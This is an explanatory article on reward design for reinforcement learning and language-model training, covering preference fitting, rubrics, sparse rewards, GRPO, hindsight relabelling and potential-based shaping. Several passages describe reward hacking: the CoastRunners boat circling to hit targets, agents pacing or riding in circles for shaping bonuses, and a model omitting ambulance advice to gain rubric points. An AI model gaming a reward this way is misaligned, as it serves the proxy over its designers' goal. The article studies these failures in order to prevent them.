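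Suppose 99% of raters prefer a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, so the fitted difference in reward is ln 99, or about 4.6. Suppose also that only 60% prefer the safer of two pieces of medical advice, because the danger is hard to spot. That difference is ln 1.5, or about 0.4. A language model that maximises expected reward will then raise the chance of giving the dangerous advice by up to 11 percentage points to avoid a 1% chance of a spelling mistake. The fitted rewards imply this trade-off even though the raters never compared spelling mistakes with medical risks.

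### Cycles and pooled raters

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, and that raters compare each pair equally often. The log odds around this cycle add up to 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08. But the differences between the rewards add up to zero, since (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0, so no three rewards fit these odds exactly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, in general, an exact fit exists if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle.

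The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards predict the correct total number of wins for each response. With three comparisons of each pair, every response wins three times and loses three times. Equal rewards predict these totals, so the best fit gives A, B and C the same reward. This fit predicts even odds for each pair, although the raters favoured one response in each pair by two to one.

The result changes if raters see some pairs more often than others. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit minimises an average error that weights each pair by how often it appears. If raters compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the rewards come out at about 0.29 for A, 0 for C and −0.29 for B. If they instead compare B with C ten times as often, B comes first and C last. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, so the rankings differ only because the developers collected the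 comparisons in different proportions.

Such a cycle can arise even when every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of the raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Training the language model with equal rewards then favors none of the three responses, even though no rater considers them equally good.

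In social choice theory, this is a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward function can reproduce the majority's choice on every pair of responses if and only if there is no such cycle. This condition is weaker than an exact Bradley–Terry fit, because the reward function only has to match the direction of each majority. They also prove that, under a standard model of random rankings with at least three raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

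Even with cycles, a reward function would represent most of the majority preferences correctly and misrepresent some. If three raters each rank three responses at random, the chance that their majority preferences form a cycle is 12 in 216, or about 6%. Ten responses contain 120 groups of three, so we should expect about seven of those groups to form cycles.

Pooling can lose information even without a cycle. If 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, short answers get a reward that is 0.4 higher. A language model trained only to maximise this reward would give everyone short answers. The same 60% could also come from raters who are all nearly indifferent, and we can't tell which from the comparisons alone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that a mixture of rater types cannot be identified from choices between pairs, only from rankings of three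 or more responses.

Liu and colleagues discuss an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback. It estimates the probability that raters prefer one response to another, without assigning either a reward. Two language models are then trained against each other, each to produce responses that raters would prefer to the other's. In the three-way cycle above, the solution is to give each response a third of the time. If one response beats every other by a majority, the solution is always to give that one, so with this method, too, the 40% who want detailed answers don't get them.

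### How often real judgments break the model

According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, human preferences do form cycles, which happens when different qualities decide different comparisons. A cycle in pooled votes doesn't show that individual raters are inconsistent, because it may also come from combining groups of raters, as in the example with three groups.

Individual raters sometimes change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same responses again after three days. They chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Ignoring ties, 68% is what we would expect if people picked one side 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this kind of noise, but some of the disagreement between raters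 evidently comes from individual raters being inconsistent.

Developers also use language models as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two now long-outdated OpenAI models compare three language models' responses to the same instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments formed a cycle on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair. The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions. Averaging helps with ranking language models, but a reward model has to score the responses to each instruction separately.

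Rewards can fit the data well and still be wrong. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out that a consistent habit, such as picking whichever answer has the more familiar format, fits the formula perfectly. The habit then becomes part of the reward, even if the raters would reject it on reflection.

### Rubrics, checks and penalties

Developers of language models often add up several kinds of reward. A rubric lists criteria for a good response with points for each, and another model judges which criteria a response meets. Developers may also include a verifiable reward for a correct final answer and a penalty for excessive length or poor style. The total is a weighted sum, so it sets exchange rates between its components and has the same limits as any other sum with fixed weights.

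Suppose a rubric for medical questions gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, and 4 points each for explaining the likely cause, asking about other symptoms and using plain language. A response that meets the last three criteria but never mentions an ambulance gets 12 points, so it beats one that mentions only the ambulance. The designer could raise the first weight, or make the first criterion a condition for getting any points. Even with the condition, if the model maximises its average score, points on other questions can make up for omitting the ambulance on some. A model that omits it on 2% of questions and gets all 12 points from the other criteria on the rest averages 11.76, which beats a model that never omits it but averages 11.

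A rater who attends to a different criterion in each comparison can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no fixed weighting of the criteria can produce. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built a dataset with such cycles from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. For each prompt, it used three responses that beat one another in a circle, each on a different quality, and a fourth that beat all three. That makes six pairs, and a single score can get at most five of them right, or 83%. Two preference models designed to represent cycles first reached 75% by learning that the fourth response was best. They then approached 100% as they learned the circle, except for a version that had too few dimensions. Because the data were constructed to contain cycles, the experiment doesn't show how often single scores fail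 in practice, or whether language models trained with the alternative give better answers.

The weights a designer writes down may also differ from those that take effect in training. Some widely used methods generate several responses to the same question, subtract the group's average score from each score, and divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and every response loses 0.01 per 1,000 tokens (pieces of words). If four responses have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens and only the two longest are correct, their rescaled scores are −0.99, −1.01, 1.01 and 0.99, so length hardly matters. If all four are correct, the rescaled scores are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and length alone determines them. Reducing the penalty to 0.001 would not change these last four scores.

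## Sparse rewards and how agents learn from them

Designers can avoid most of these weighting problems by rewarding success and nothing else. A sparse reward is zero, or the same constant, on nearly all transitions and differs only at rare events such as success. Three forms are common:

- A goal reward gives 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 on all other transitions.
- A step cost gives −1 on every transition until the agent reaches the goal, which ends the episode.
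- A final result gives +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end, and 0 before then.

*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the step cost an extreme case of sparse reward, even though it is never zero, because the reward is the same on every transition and only the total separates a good run from a bad one.

### What a sparse reward counts

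Success is usually easier to define than progress. A program can compare a final answer with the correct one, but it is hard to say what half a proof is worth. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, mention a robot that learned to stack bricks from a cost function with five terms that had to be carefully weighted. A reward for having one brick on top of the other needs no weights, and the designer doesn't have to know how a good robot would move.

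The three forms give these returns for the parcel robot. The goal reward uses γ = 0.99, and the other two have no discounting. Under the final-result form, the robot loses if it hasn't delivered the parcel after 10 steps.

| What happens | Goal reward | Step cost | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, vase stands | 0.980 | −3 | +1 |
| Short route, vase breaks | 0.980 | −3 | +1 |
| Long route | 0.941 | −7 | +1 |
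| Robot never leaves the start | 0 | −1 per step, forever | −1 |

None of the three rewards depends on what happens to the vase. Under the final result, the two routes tie because every delivery before the deadline is equally good. The goal reward favours the short route only because of the discount, which also sets an exchange rate between speed and failure. Since 0.99⁴ is about 0.961, the robot should accept a risk of up to 3.9% of never delivering the parcel to save four steps. A sparse reward therefore still sets exchange rates, and it gives zero weight to everything it leaves out, including the vase.

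For language models, the usual sparse reward is a verifiable reward, which is 1 if an answer passes an automatic check and 0 if it doesn't. A correct answer earns the same reward whether it comes from a careful solution, a faulty argument or a lucky guess. On a question with four options, a random guess is correct a quarter of the time.

A reward of 0 can also have several causes. In *Hints, Critics, and Teachers*, Fu (2026) tested a small model on visual maths problems. Only 3.5% of its answers passed a check that required a particular format, but 43.4% were right when Fu scored the same answers by their meaning. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a number puzzle in which a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer. The model got no reward, whatever its skill at the puzzle, until Verma raised the limit.

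Sparse rewards can lead to better final behaviour than more detailed ones. Vasan and colleagues trained a simulated two-joint arm to move its fingertip to a target, with 30 runs for each of three reward functions. The first subtracted the distance to the target at every step and gave 1 for each step inside it. The second gave 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere. The third gave a penalty at every step until the fingertip arrived almost at rest. The arm learned fastest with the distance reward and slowest with the step penalty. After training, though, the arms with the step penalty reached the target about three times as fast in the easy version of the task and twice as fast in the hard one. In the hard version, they also scored higher on the distance reward than the arms trained on it. Part of the difference may come from the requirement to arrive almost at rest, which the other two reward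 functions lacked.

### Finding a first success

An agent that has never succeeded has no evidence about which actions are better. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a string of n bits. The agent flips one bit per step and receives −1 unless the string matches a randomly chosen target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, so an agent that searches at random will practically never receive any other reward. A standard algorithm of the time solved the task only for strings of up to 13 bits.

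Programs that learned chess and Go from wins and losses in the 2010s largely avoided this problem by playing against copies of themselves. An equally strong opponent loses about as often as it wins, so these programs always had some wins to learn from. The difficulty of controlling a robot arm or solving a maths problem doesn't adjust to the learner's skill in this way.

Vasan and colleagues found that an untrained policy's success rate predicts whether learning will work. Their rule of thumb is at least 10 chance successes in 20,000 steps. The time limit on each attempt affects this number, because the agent may run out of time under a short limit or stay stuck somewhere useless under a long one. They therefore treat the limit as part of the learning method, not the goal. When time runs out, the robot moves to a new starting position and the penalties keep adding up. At −1 per step and −20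 per reset, an agent that uses up three limits of 100 steps and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385. With limits chosen this way, four real robots learned tasks from camera images within two to three hours.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured the effect of the starting success rate. They rewarded small language models only for producing a particular film quotation. Before applying this reward, they trained a second copy of each model on examples of the quotation, which raised its starting rate.

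| Model | Starting rate | After reinforcement learning | Starting rate with examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The largest model failed completely without examples and succeeded completely with them, so size doesn't explain the pattern. There is no universal threshold either. On a competition maths problem, a model that started at 3.9% reached only 10% with a sparse reward, although a similar starting rate had been enough for the quotation. (Grading the intermediate steps as well raised the result to 92%, but this changes the reward function.)

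### Tracing a success to its causes

Once an agent succeeds, it still has to work out which of its steps mattered, a problem known as credit assignment. Suppose the parcel robot receives only the goal reward. It keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state, and all the estimates start at 0. After every step, it moves the estimate for that step towards

r + γ × (the best estimate available in the next state).

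When the agent first completes the long route, only its estimate for the last step changes, because every earlier step leads to a state where all the estimates are still 0. The second trip also changes the estimate for the sixth step, and the estimate for the first step doesn't change until the seventh trip. Replaying stored transitions makes this faster, but the information still moves back from the door one step at a time.

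The step penalty has the advantage of making the robot explore even before its first delivery. If all the estimates start at 0, every action the robot has tried soon looks worse than those it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones.

### When a whole group fails

Many developers train language models on verifiable rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model generates a group of answers to each question, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct, the average is 0.25, so before the division the correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and the other three have −0.25 each. The division changes the size of an advantage but not its sign. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage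 less likely.

If all four answers are wrong, the average is 0 and so is every advantage. The model learns nothing from the question, however close one of the answers came. It also learns nothing if all four are right. As *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the model can learn only from questions where its answers get different rewards.

If each answer is correct with probability p, all G answers in a group are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. When p is 3.6%, this probability is about 86% for groups of 4, 56% for groups of 16, and 10% for groups of 64.

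These figures assume that all questions are equally hard. Suppose instead that the model solves 18% of the questions one time in five and never solves the rest, which also averages 3.6%. Then 89% of groups of 4 contain no correct answer, and neither do 83% of groups of 16. Larger groups help much less in this case, because most of the extra answers go to questions that the model can't solve.

Measurements from 2026 suggest that such differences between questions matter a lot. Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, trained a small model on programming tasks with groups of 4 answers, and 83% of its answers received no reward. They found that 74% of groups were uniform, meaning all wrong or all right, compared with the roughly 47% expected if all the tasks had been equally hard. *EP-GRPO* (2026) counted uniform groups over nearly 17,000 steps of training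 on maths problems. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated the share of uniform groups from a model's recorded success rates on 215,608 maths problems.

| Source | Task | Group size | Uniform groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu | Visual maths, hard problems only | 4 | 85–97% all wrong at the start |
| Singh and colleagues | Programming | 4 | 74% |
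| *EP-GRPO* | Maths | 8 | 54% early in training, 62% late |
| Bay and Yearick | Maths | 4 | 59% |
| Bay and Yearick | Maths | 8 | 44% |
| Bay and Yearick | Maths | 64 | 17% |

In Bay and Yearick's data, 11.2% of the problems had the same result on all 64 recorded attempts. They conclude that no group size would help with these problems. That is too pessimistic for some of them, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

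A high share of uniform groups can mean that the questions are too hard or too easy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that roughly 90% of groups failed entirely at the start of one task, and that this share fell as the model improved. Late in training, uniform groups may consist of correct answers, which probably explains at least part of the rise in *EP-GRPO*. In one run Verma describes, the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the task was far too hard. In another, with a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths, the reward was zero on 70% of steps and Verma nearly stopped the run, but the model was learning steadily from the other steps. He recommends logging the shares of all-wrong and all-right groups separately, since all-wrong groups call for easier questions and all-right groups for harder ones.

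### Getting more out of mixed groups

A simple response to uniform groups is to discard them and draw new questions until the batch is full, as the method DAPO does. This avoids wasted updates, but the model still has to write every answer, because DAPO discards a group only after it is complete (*Selective Rollout*, 2026). At a success rate of 3.6%, about one in seven groups of four answers is mixed, so finding a useful group takes about 29 answers, close to the average of 28 needed for a single success. Another method, GRESO, tries to avoid this work by predicting from earlier rounds which questions will give uniform groups.

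The weight on mixed groups also matters. Bay and Yearick prove that if k of G answers are correct, GRPO's update is √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average direction that favours the correct answers and the average direction that favours the incorrect ones. For groups of 8, this factor is 0.33 with one correct answer and 0.5 with four. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which squares the factor to 0.11 and 0.25. A group with one correct answer therefore gets about two thirds the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO, but less than half under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial questions, the average success rate on the hardest quarter reached 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO.

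Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO*, propose giving failures less weight than successes. They trained a small model to find faults in mobile networks, where GRPO reached an average reward of 0.73. Multiplying the advantages of failed answers by 0.6 raised this to 0.83, and a version that adjusts the factor automatically reached 0.84. Ignoring failures gave only 0.71, and the model's answers shrank to 16 tokens on average. Sana and colleagues attribute the gain to failures outnumbering successes and so dominating the update. This can't be the whole explanation, because the advantages in a group add up to zero, so one success at +0.75 balances three failures at −0.25. Failures could still dominate for other reasons, such as being longer.

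GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, as Sana and colleagues describe, so it doesn't assign credit to individual steps. If a successful answer contains a mistake and later corrects it, training makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. Mistakes should occur more often in failed answers, so these errors in credit partly cancel over many answers, but this takes a lot of data. *TRCA* (2026) adds that when every attempt at a long task fails, an attempt that got most of the steps right receives the same outcome reward as one that got none right.

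### Treating failures as successes at another goal

Andrychowicz and colleagues give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. A standard algorithm learns only that the shot failed, although it would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Their method, hindsight experience replay, stores each attempt twice, once with the intended goal and once with a goal the agent reached.

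For a worked example, take four bits that start at 0000, with 1011 as the target. The agent flips the second bit and then the third, so it ends at 0110 and has received −1 twice. The second step goes into memory in two versions:

| State | Action | Next state | Goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0100 | Flip the third bit | 0110 | 1011 | −1 |
| 0100 | Flip the third bit | 0110 | 0110 | 0 |

The second version counts as a success. The agent's network takes both the state and the goal as input, so it can learn to flip the third bit when only that bit differs from the goal. What it learns also applies to getting from 1001 to the original target. With this change, the algorithm that had solved the task only up to 13 bits solved it with 50. The method also let a simulated robot arm learn to push, slide and lift objects from success-or-failure rewards.

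The reward rule stays the same but is applied to a different goal. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. The learning algorithm must be able to learn from experience gathered while pursuing a different goal. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) extended the idea to methods that adjust the policy directly.

Chance can mislead an agent that learns this way. If somebody buys a lottery ticket, wins a toaster, and relabels the purchase as an attempt to get a toaster, buying tickets looks like a reliable way to get one. Replaying experience with its original goals too brings some of the failures back into the data, which reduces the bias but doesn't generally remove it.

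Relabelling is harder when the goal is an instruction in ordinary language, because the instruction that the agent fulfilled has to be identified. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that can interpret video to do this. Suppose a robot fails every attempt to put a green container in a bowl, but in one attempt it puts a roll of tape in the bowl. The training program picks one of the failed attempts at random. The model checks whether that attempt contains anything meaningful and, if so, writes a new instruction for it, such as "put the tape in the bowl". It then scores every attempt in the group on that instruction with 0, 0.5 or 1. The attempts need to share an instruction because GRPO compares them with one another.

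On simulated tasks, plain GRPO could use only 20–40% of its groups, and relabelling raised this to 70–80%. With relabelling, the robot needed about a fifth as many attempts to reach the level where GRPO stopped improving. On a real robot arm, 160 attempts raised the success rate from zero to 56%, compared with 22% for GRPO. The original task keeps its reward, but a fallible model assigns the rewards for the relabelled tasks. Xu and colleagues found that the gains shrank if that model couldn't reject an attempt or answer "unsure".

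Some tasks for language models also allow relabelling. If a model has to make 24 from 3, 5 and 7 but gets 3 × 5 + 7 = 22, a trainer can change the target in the question to 22, as *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) proposes. *AgentHER* (2026) relabels failed runs of language-model agents. It accepts a new goal only if the agent's observations support everything the goal implies and two independent judge models assign high confidence that the run achieved it. But if a model answers 381 when asked for 17 × 23, the trainer has no natural goal to substitute.

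### Making success more likely at first

Other methods keep the goal unchanged and raise the agent's chance of reaching it. With demonstrations, the agent learns to imitate successful examples before reinforcement learning starts, as with the film quotation. Too much imitation can make the agent's answers too similar, which again produces uniform groups. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) links this problem to overtraining on examples and reports that 85% of groups gave no signal at the worst point of training.

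Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, report that training a model on its own unchecked answers before introducing rewards can help. Across six small models, this raised the final average score on maths tests by 0.4 to 3.1 points compared with using rewards throughout. Gains this small could easily depend on the choice of test.

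The agent can also start closer to the goal. Suppose the parcel robot has four possible moves at each of the seven steps of the long route, only one of them is right, and a wrong move ends the attempt. A robot that moves at random then succeeds once in 4⁷ = 16,384 attempts. If it starts one step from the door, it succeeds once in four. Once it has learned the last step, the designer can move the start back by one, and so on. Similarly, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a robot to lift a box by starting half the attempts with the box already in the gripper. They later found this unnecessary if some target positions were on the table rather than in the air. Verma's remedy for the run with 156 steps of zero reward was an easier task, followed by gradually harder ones.

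The equivalent for a language model is to give it the first part of a correct solution as a hint and have it complete the rest. In Fu's tests, giving the model half of a solution raised its success rate from 7.2% to 34.4%. If the questions were equally hard, this would reduce the share of groups of 4 attempts in which every attempt fails from 74% to 19%. The trainer phases the hints out, so the model eventually works from the question alone, under the original reward.

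A stronger model can also act as a teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 50% and the student gives it 10%, the advantage is ln 5, or about 1.6. Every token gets a signal, even if the final answer is wrong. However, distillation alone replaces the goal of solving the problem with the goal of resembling the teacher. To keep the original goal, the trainer has to combine distillation with the reward and reduce the teacher's influence over time.

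Singh and colleagues use a second model as a critic that comments on the student's first answer. The student then tries again, and the checker scores the second answer. On a standard set of maths problems, a model trained with GRPO alone solved 36.6%, and adding a fixed critic raised this to 39.6%. Training the critic too, by rewarding it for comments that led to correct second answers, raised it to 46.6%. They conclude that a comment can be correct without helping the student.

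### Eleven methods on the same problems

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on different models and tasks, so the results are hard to compare. In August 2026, Fu published a comparison of eleven methods under the same conditions. Each method trained the same two-billion-parameter model on 20,830 visual maths problems for 500 steps, with 256 questions per step and four answers per question. Before training, the model answered 3.6% of the problems correctly.

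One method was plain GRPO. Three used hints, four used a larger model as a teacher, and one combined hints with a teacher. The other two trained a value critic, a network that estimates how likely an unfinished answer is to end up correct, which lets the trainer give different tokens different credit. Fu tested the resulting models on 800 held-out problems of the same kind and on 477 problems from a separate collection, DynaMath. Another language model graded the answers without information about which method had produced them.

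| Method | Held-out problems | DynaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Hints, with extra imitation of the hint (stronger) | 52.4% | 32.9% |
| Value critic that predicts a distribution | 53.6% | 31.9% |
| Hints only | 51.4% | 31.2% |
| Hints and a fading teacher | 49.4% | 30.8% |
| Hints, with extra imitation of the hint (weaker) | 52.0% | 30.8% |
| Reward and a fading teacher | 49.6% | 30.6% |
| Reward, with a teacher for failed answers only | 40.8% | 29.1% |
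| Teacher only | 40.5% | 29.1% |
| Teacher only, starting from parts of its answers | 38.8% | 28.1% |
| Plain GRPO | 41.0% | 27.5% |
| Value critic that predicts a single number | 39.2% | 27.0% |
| No training | about 0% | 25.8% |

Plain GRPO reached 41% on the held-out problems, although 85–97% of its groups failed entirely at the start. With 256 groups per step, that still left about 8 to 38 mixed groups to learn from. Hints added 10 to 11 points, and also imitating the hint text made no measurable difference. The two value critics differed only in how they represented their estimates, but their results were 14.4 points apart. According to Fu, the single-number critic started with very inaccurate estimates and never caught up.

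Fu says the two teacher-only methods did poorly because a student can't surpass the teacher it imitates. The teacher solved only 27.9% of the training problems, but both students solved about 40% of the held-out ones, which came from the same collection. Unless Fu scored the teacher more strictly, the teacher's limits can't be the full explanation.

Fu trained each method with only one random seed. In earlier tests of plain GRPO with three seeds, the results had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so the gaps of 8 points or more on the held-out problems are probably real, but the order among the best six methods means little. Fu emphasises that these six all scored higher than the other five on DynaMath, but only 1.5 points separate the two groups. Fu also found that the choice of test can reverse the ranking. The methods ranked in almost the opposite order on a third test, which had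 mostly four-option questions and on which all the models scored near chance.

Combining hints with a fading teacher worked no better than using either alone. Fu's explanation is that both help the model through the early stage in which nearly every group fails, so when one is already in use, adding the other helps little.

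## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the goal

In reward shaping, the designer adds smaller rewards for progress, so that the agent can learn from attempts that fail. Unlike hints, teachers and easier starting points, which also help an agent towards its first success, shaping changes the reward function. The extra rewards count towards the return like any others, so they can make a different policy the best one.

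### A bonus for every step forward

Suppose the parcel robot gets +10 at the door and nothing else. To speed up learning, the designer adds +1 for each step toward the door and 0 for each step away. A robot that steps forward and then back earns 1 and returns to where it started. It can repeat this forever, so without discounting, pacing earns more than any delivery. Only fairly strong discounting prevents this. From one step away, delivering is worth 11 and pacing forever is worth γ/(1 − γ²), which is more than 11 when the discount factor γ is above about 0.956.

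The bonus also distorts the choice between the two routes. On the long route, the agent moves away from the door for two steps and then towards it for five, so it collects five bonuses, compared with three on the short route.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) reports this problem in an agent that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The first experiments rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to a row of four positions with the goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step to the right adds a bonus of 3. One step right and one step left then give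 a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent does better by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a boat that also went in circles. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course, and assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

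*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the targets as a badly designed shaping reward. By OpenAI's account, however, the points for hitting them were the game's own score, not a bonus added to speed up learning. This affects the remedy, because a better kind of bonus can protect a reward for finishing only if there is one, and OpenAI would first have had to add it.

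### Why potentials cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that potential shaping avoids these problems. Given a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state, each transition earns an extra

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Without discounting, this is simply the change in potential, so a step back costs as much as the step forward earned. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

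[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and last states appears twice, with opposite signs, and cancels. After N steps only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) is left, as *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows for the general case. The starting state is the same for every policy, so Φ(s₀) doesn't affect how policies compare. In an endless task with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows. Every policy's return then changes by −Φ(s₀), which preserves the order of all policies, including the bad ones.

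For the robot, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the door, so it is −3 at the start and 0 at the door. At γ = 0.99, the bonuses for the three steps of the short route are 1.02, 1.01 and 1. The table compares the returns of three policies.

| Policy | +10 at the door only | With +1 per step closer | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 9.80 | 12.77 | 12.80 |
| Long route | 9.41 | 14.22 | 12.41 |
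| Pacing forever, starting with a step forward | 0 | 50.25 | 3.00 |

The potential adds 3 to all three, so the short route stays best and pacing stays worst.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains the result by saying that no cycle of states yields a net benefit. With discounting, this isn't literally true. A robot one step from the door loses 0.98 by stepping back and gains 1.01 by returning on the next step, so each loop brings it about 0.02 after discounting. If it paces forever, these discounted gains add up to 1, the same bonus it gets for walking through the door. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more carefully that single steps in a loop may earn a bonus, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

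Ng and colleagues prove the theorem by comparing the actions available in each state. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines Q gives the same equation for the shaped rewards, so the new value is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The value of every action in a state changes by the same amount, so the best action is still the same.

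### What has to hold when an episode ends

If a run stops after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't shrink to zero, and it can depend on what the agent did. Grześ gives an example with two endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the ending with zero reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

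The remedy is to set Φ to 0 wherever a run stops. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this includes runs cut off by a time limit. A state where one run stops can keep its usual potential on runs that pass through it. Without discounting, any other number would work if all endings shared it. With discounting, a shared potential of c would contribute γᴺc, which depends on the length of the run, so a nonzero c would reward finishing early or late.

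A potential of 0 at every ending can produce rewards that look wrong. Suppose the robot stands next to the stairwell, 15 steps from the door, and there is no discounting. Its potential is −15, so driving down the stairs brings an immediate bonus of 15. Delivering the parcel brings the same 15 spread over the trip, plus 10 at the door, so it is still the better policy. But a robot that has just begun to learn may well prefer the stairs. Müller and Kudenko warn that large shaping rewards at the end of an episode can draw exploration towards any ending, good or bad.

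The potential can change over time, but letting it depend on actions is riskier. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that a 2015 method for converting any Markov reward into potential form was found seven years later to alter the optimal policy in some cases. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) says the conversion keeps the first action of a run optimal, but later actions may not be. The researchers who found the fault proposed shrinking the extra rewards to zero by the end of training.

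### Whether other bonuses always do harm

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus doesn't have the potential form, then for some transition probabilities and some original reward function, no policy optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on selecting features for machine learning, restates this result in full.

Bonuses that lack the potential form can still be harmless in some tasks. At γ = 0.99, the parcel robot's designer can safely add 0.2 for each step closer, because the short route is then worth 10.40, the long route 10.38 and pacing 10.05. But if a delivery were worth only 5, the same bonus would make the robot pace. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can be sure a bonus is safe only if it has the potential form.

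A designer who knows which states can follow which, but not how likely each transition is, may still be limited to the potential form. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) finds that this form is still the only safe one if, whenever two different states can follow the current one, the agent has two different actions that could lead to them.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler, direct bonuses, which lack the guarantee. This is defensible when somebody can watch the trained robot and correct the bonus, but the designer has to check the robot's behavior again in each new environment.

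### A good potential is a guess at the values

The theorem holds for any Φ, so even a potential that points the robot away from the door leaves the goal intact, though it slows learning. The ideal potential is the optimal value function V*, which gives each state the expected return of the best policy from there. With +10 at the door and γ = 0.99, V* is 9.80 three steps away, 9.90 two steps away, 10 one step away, and 0 once the robot has finished.

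Under this potential, every step of the short route has a total reward of exactly 0. A step back from the last position has a reward of 0.99 × 9.90 − 10, or about −0.2. The robot can therefore tell from each reward whether its action was right, without first having to reach the door, but a designer who could write down V* would already have solved the task.

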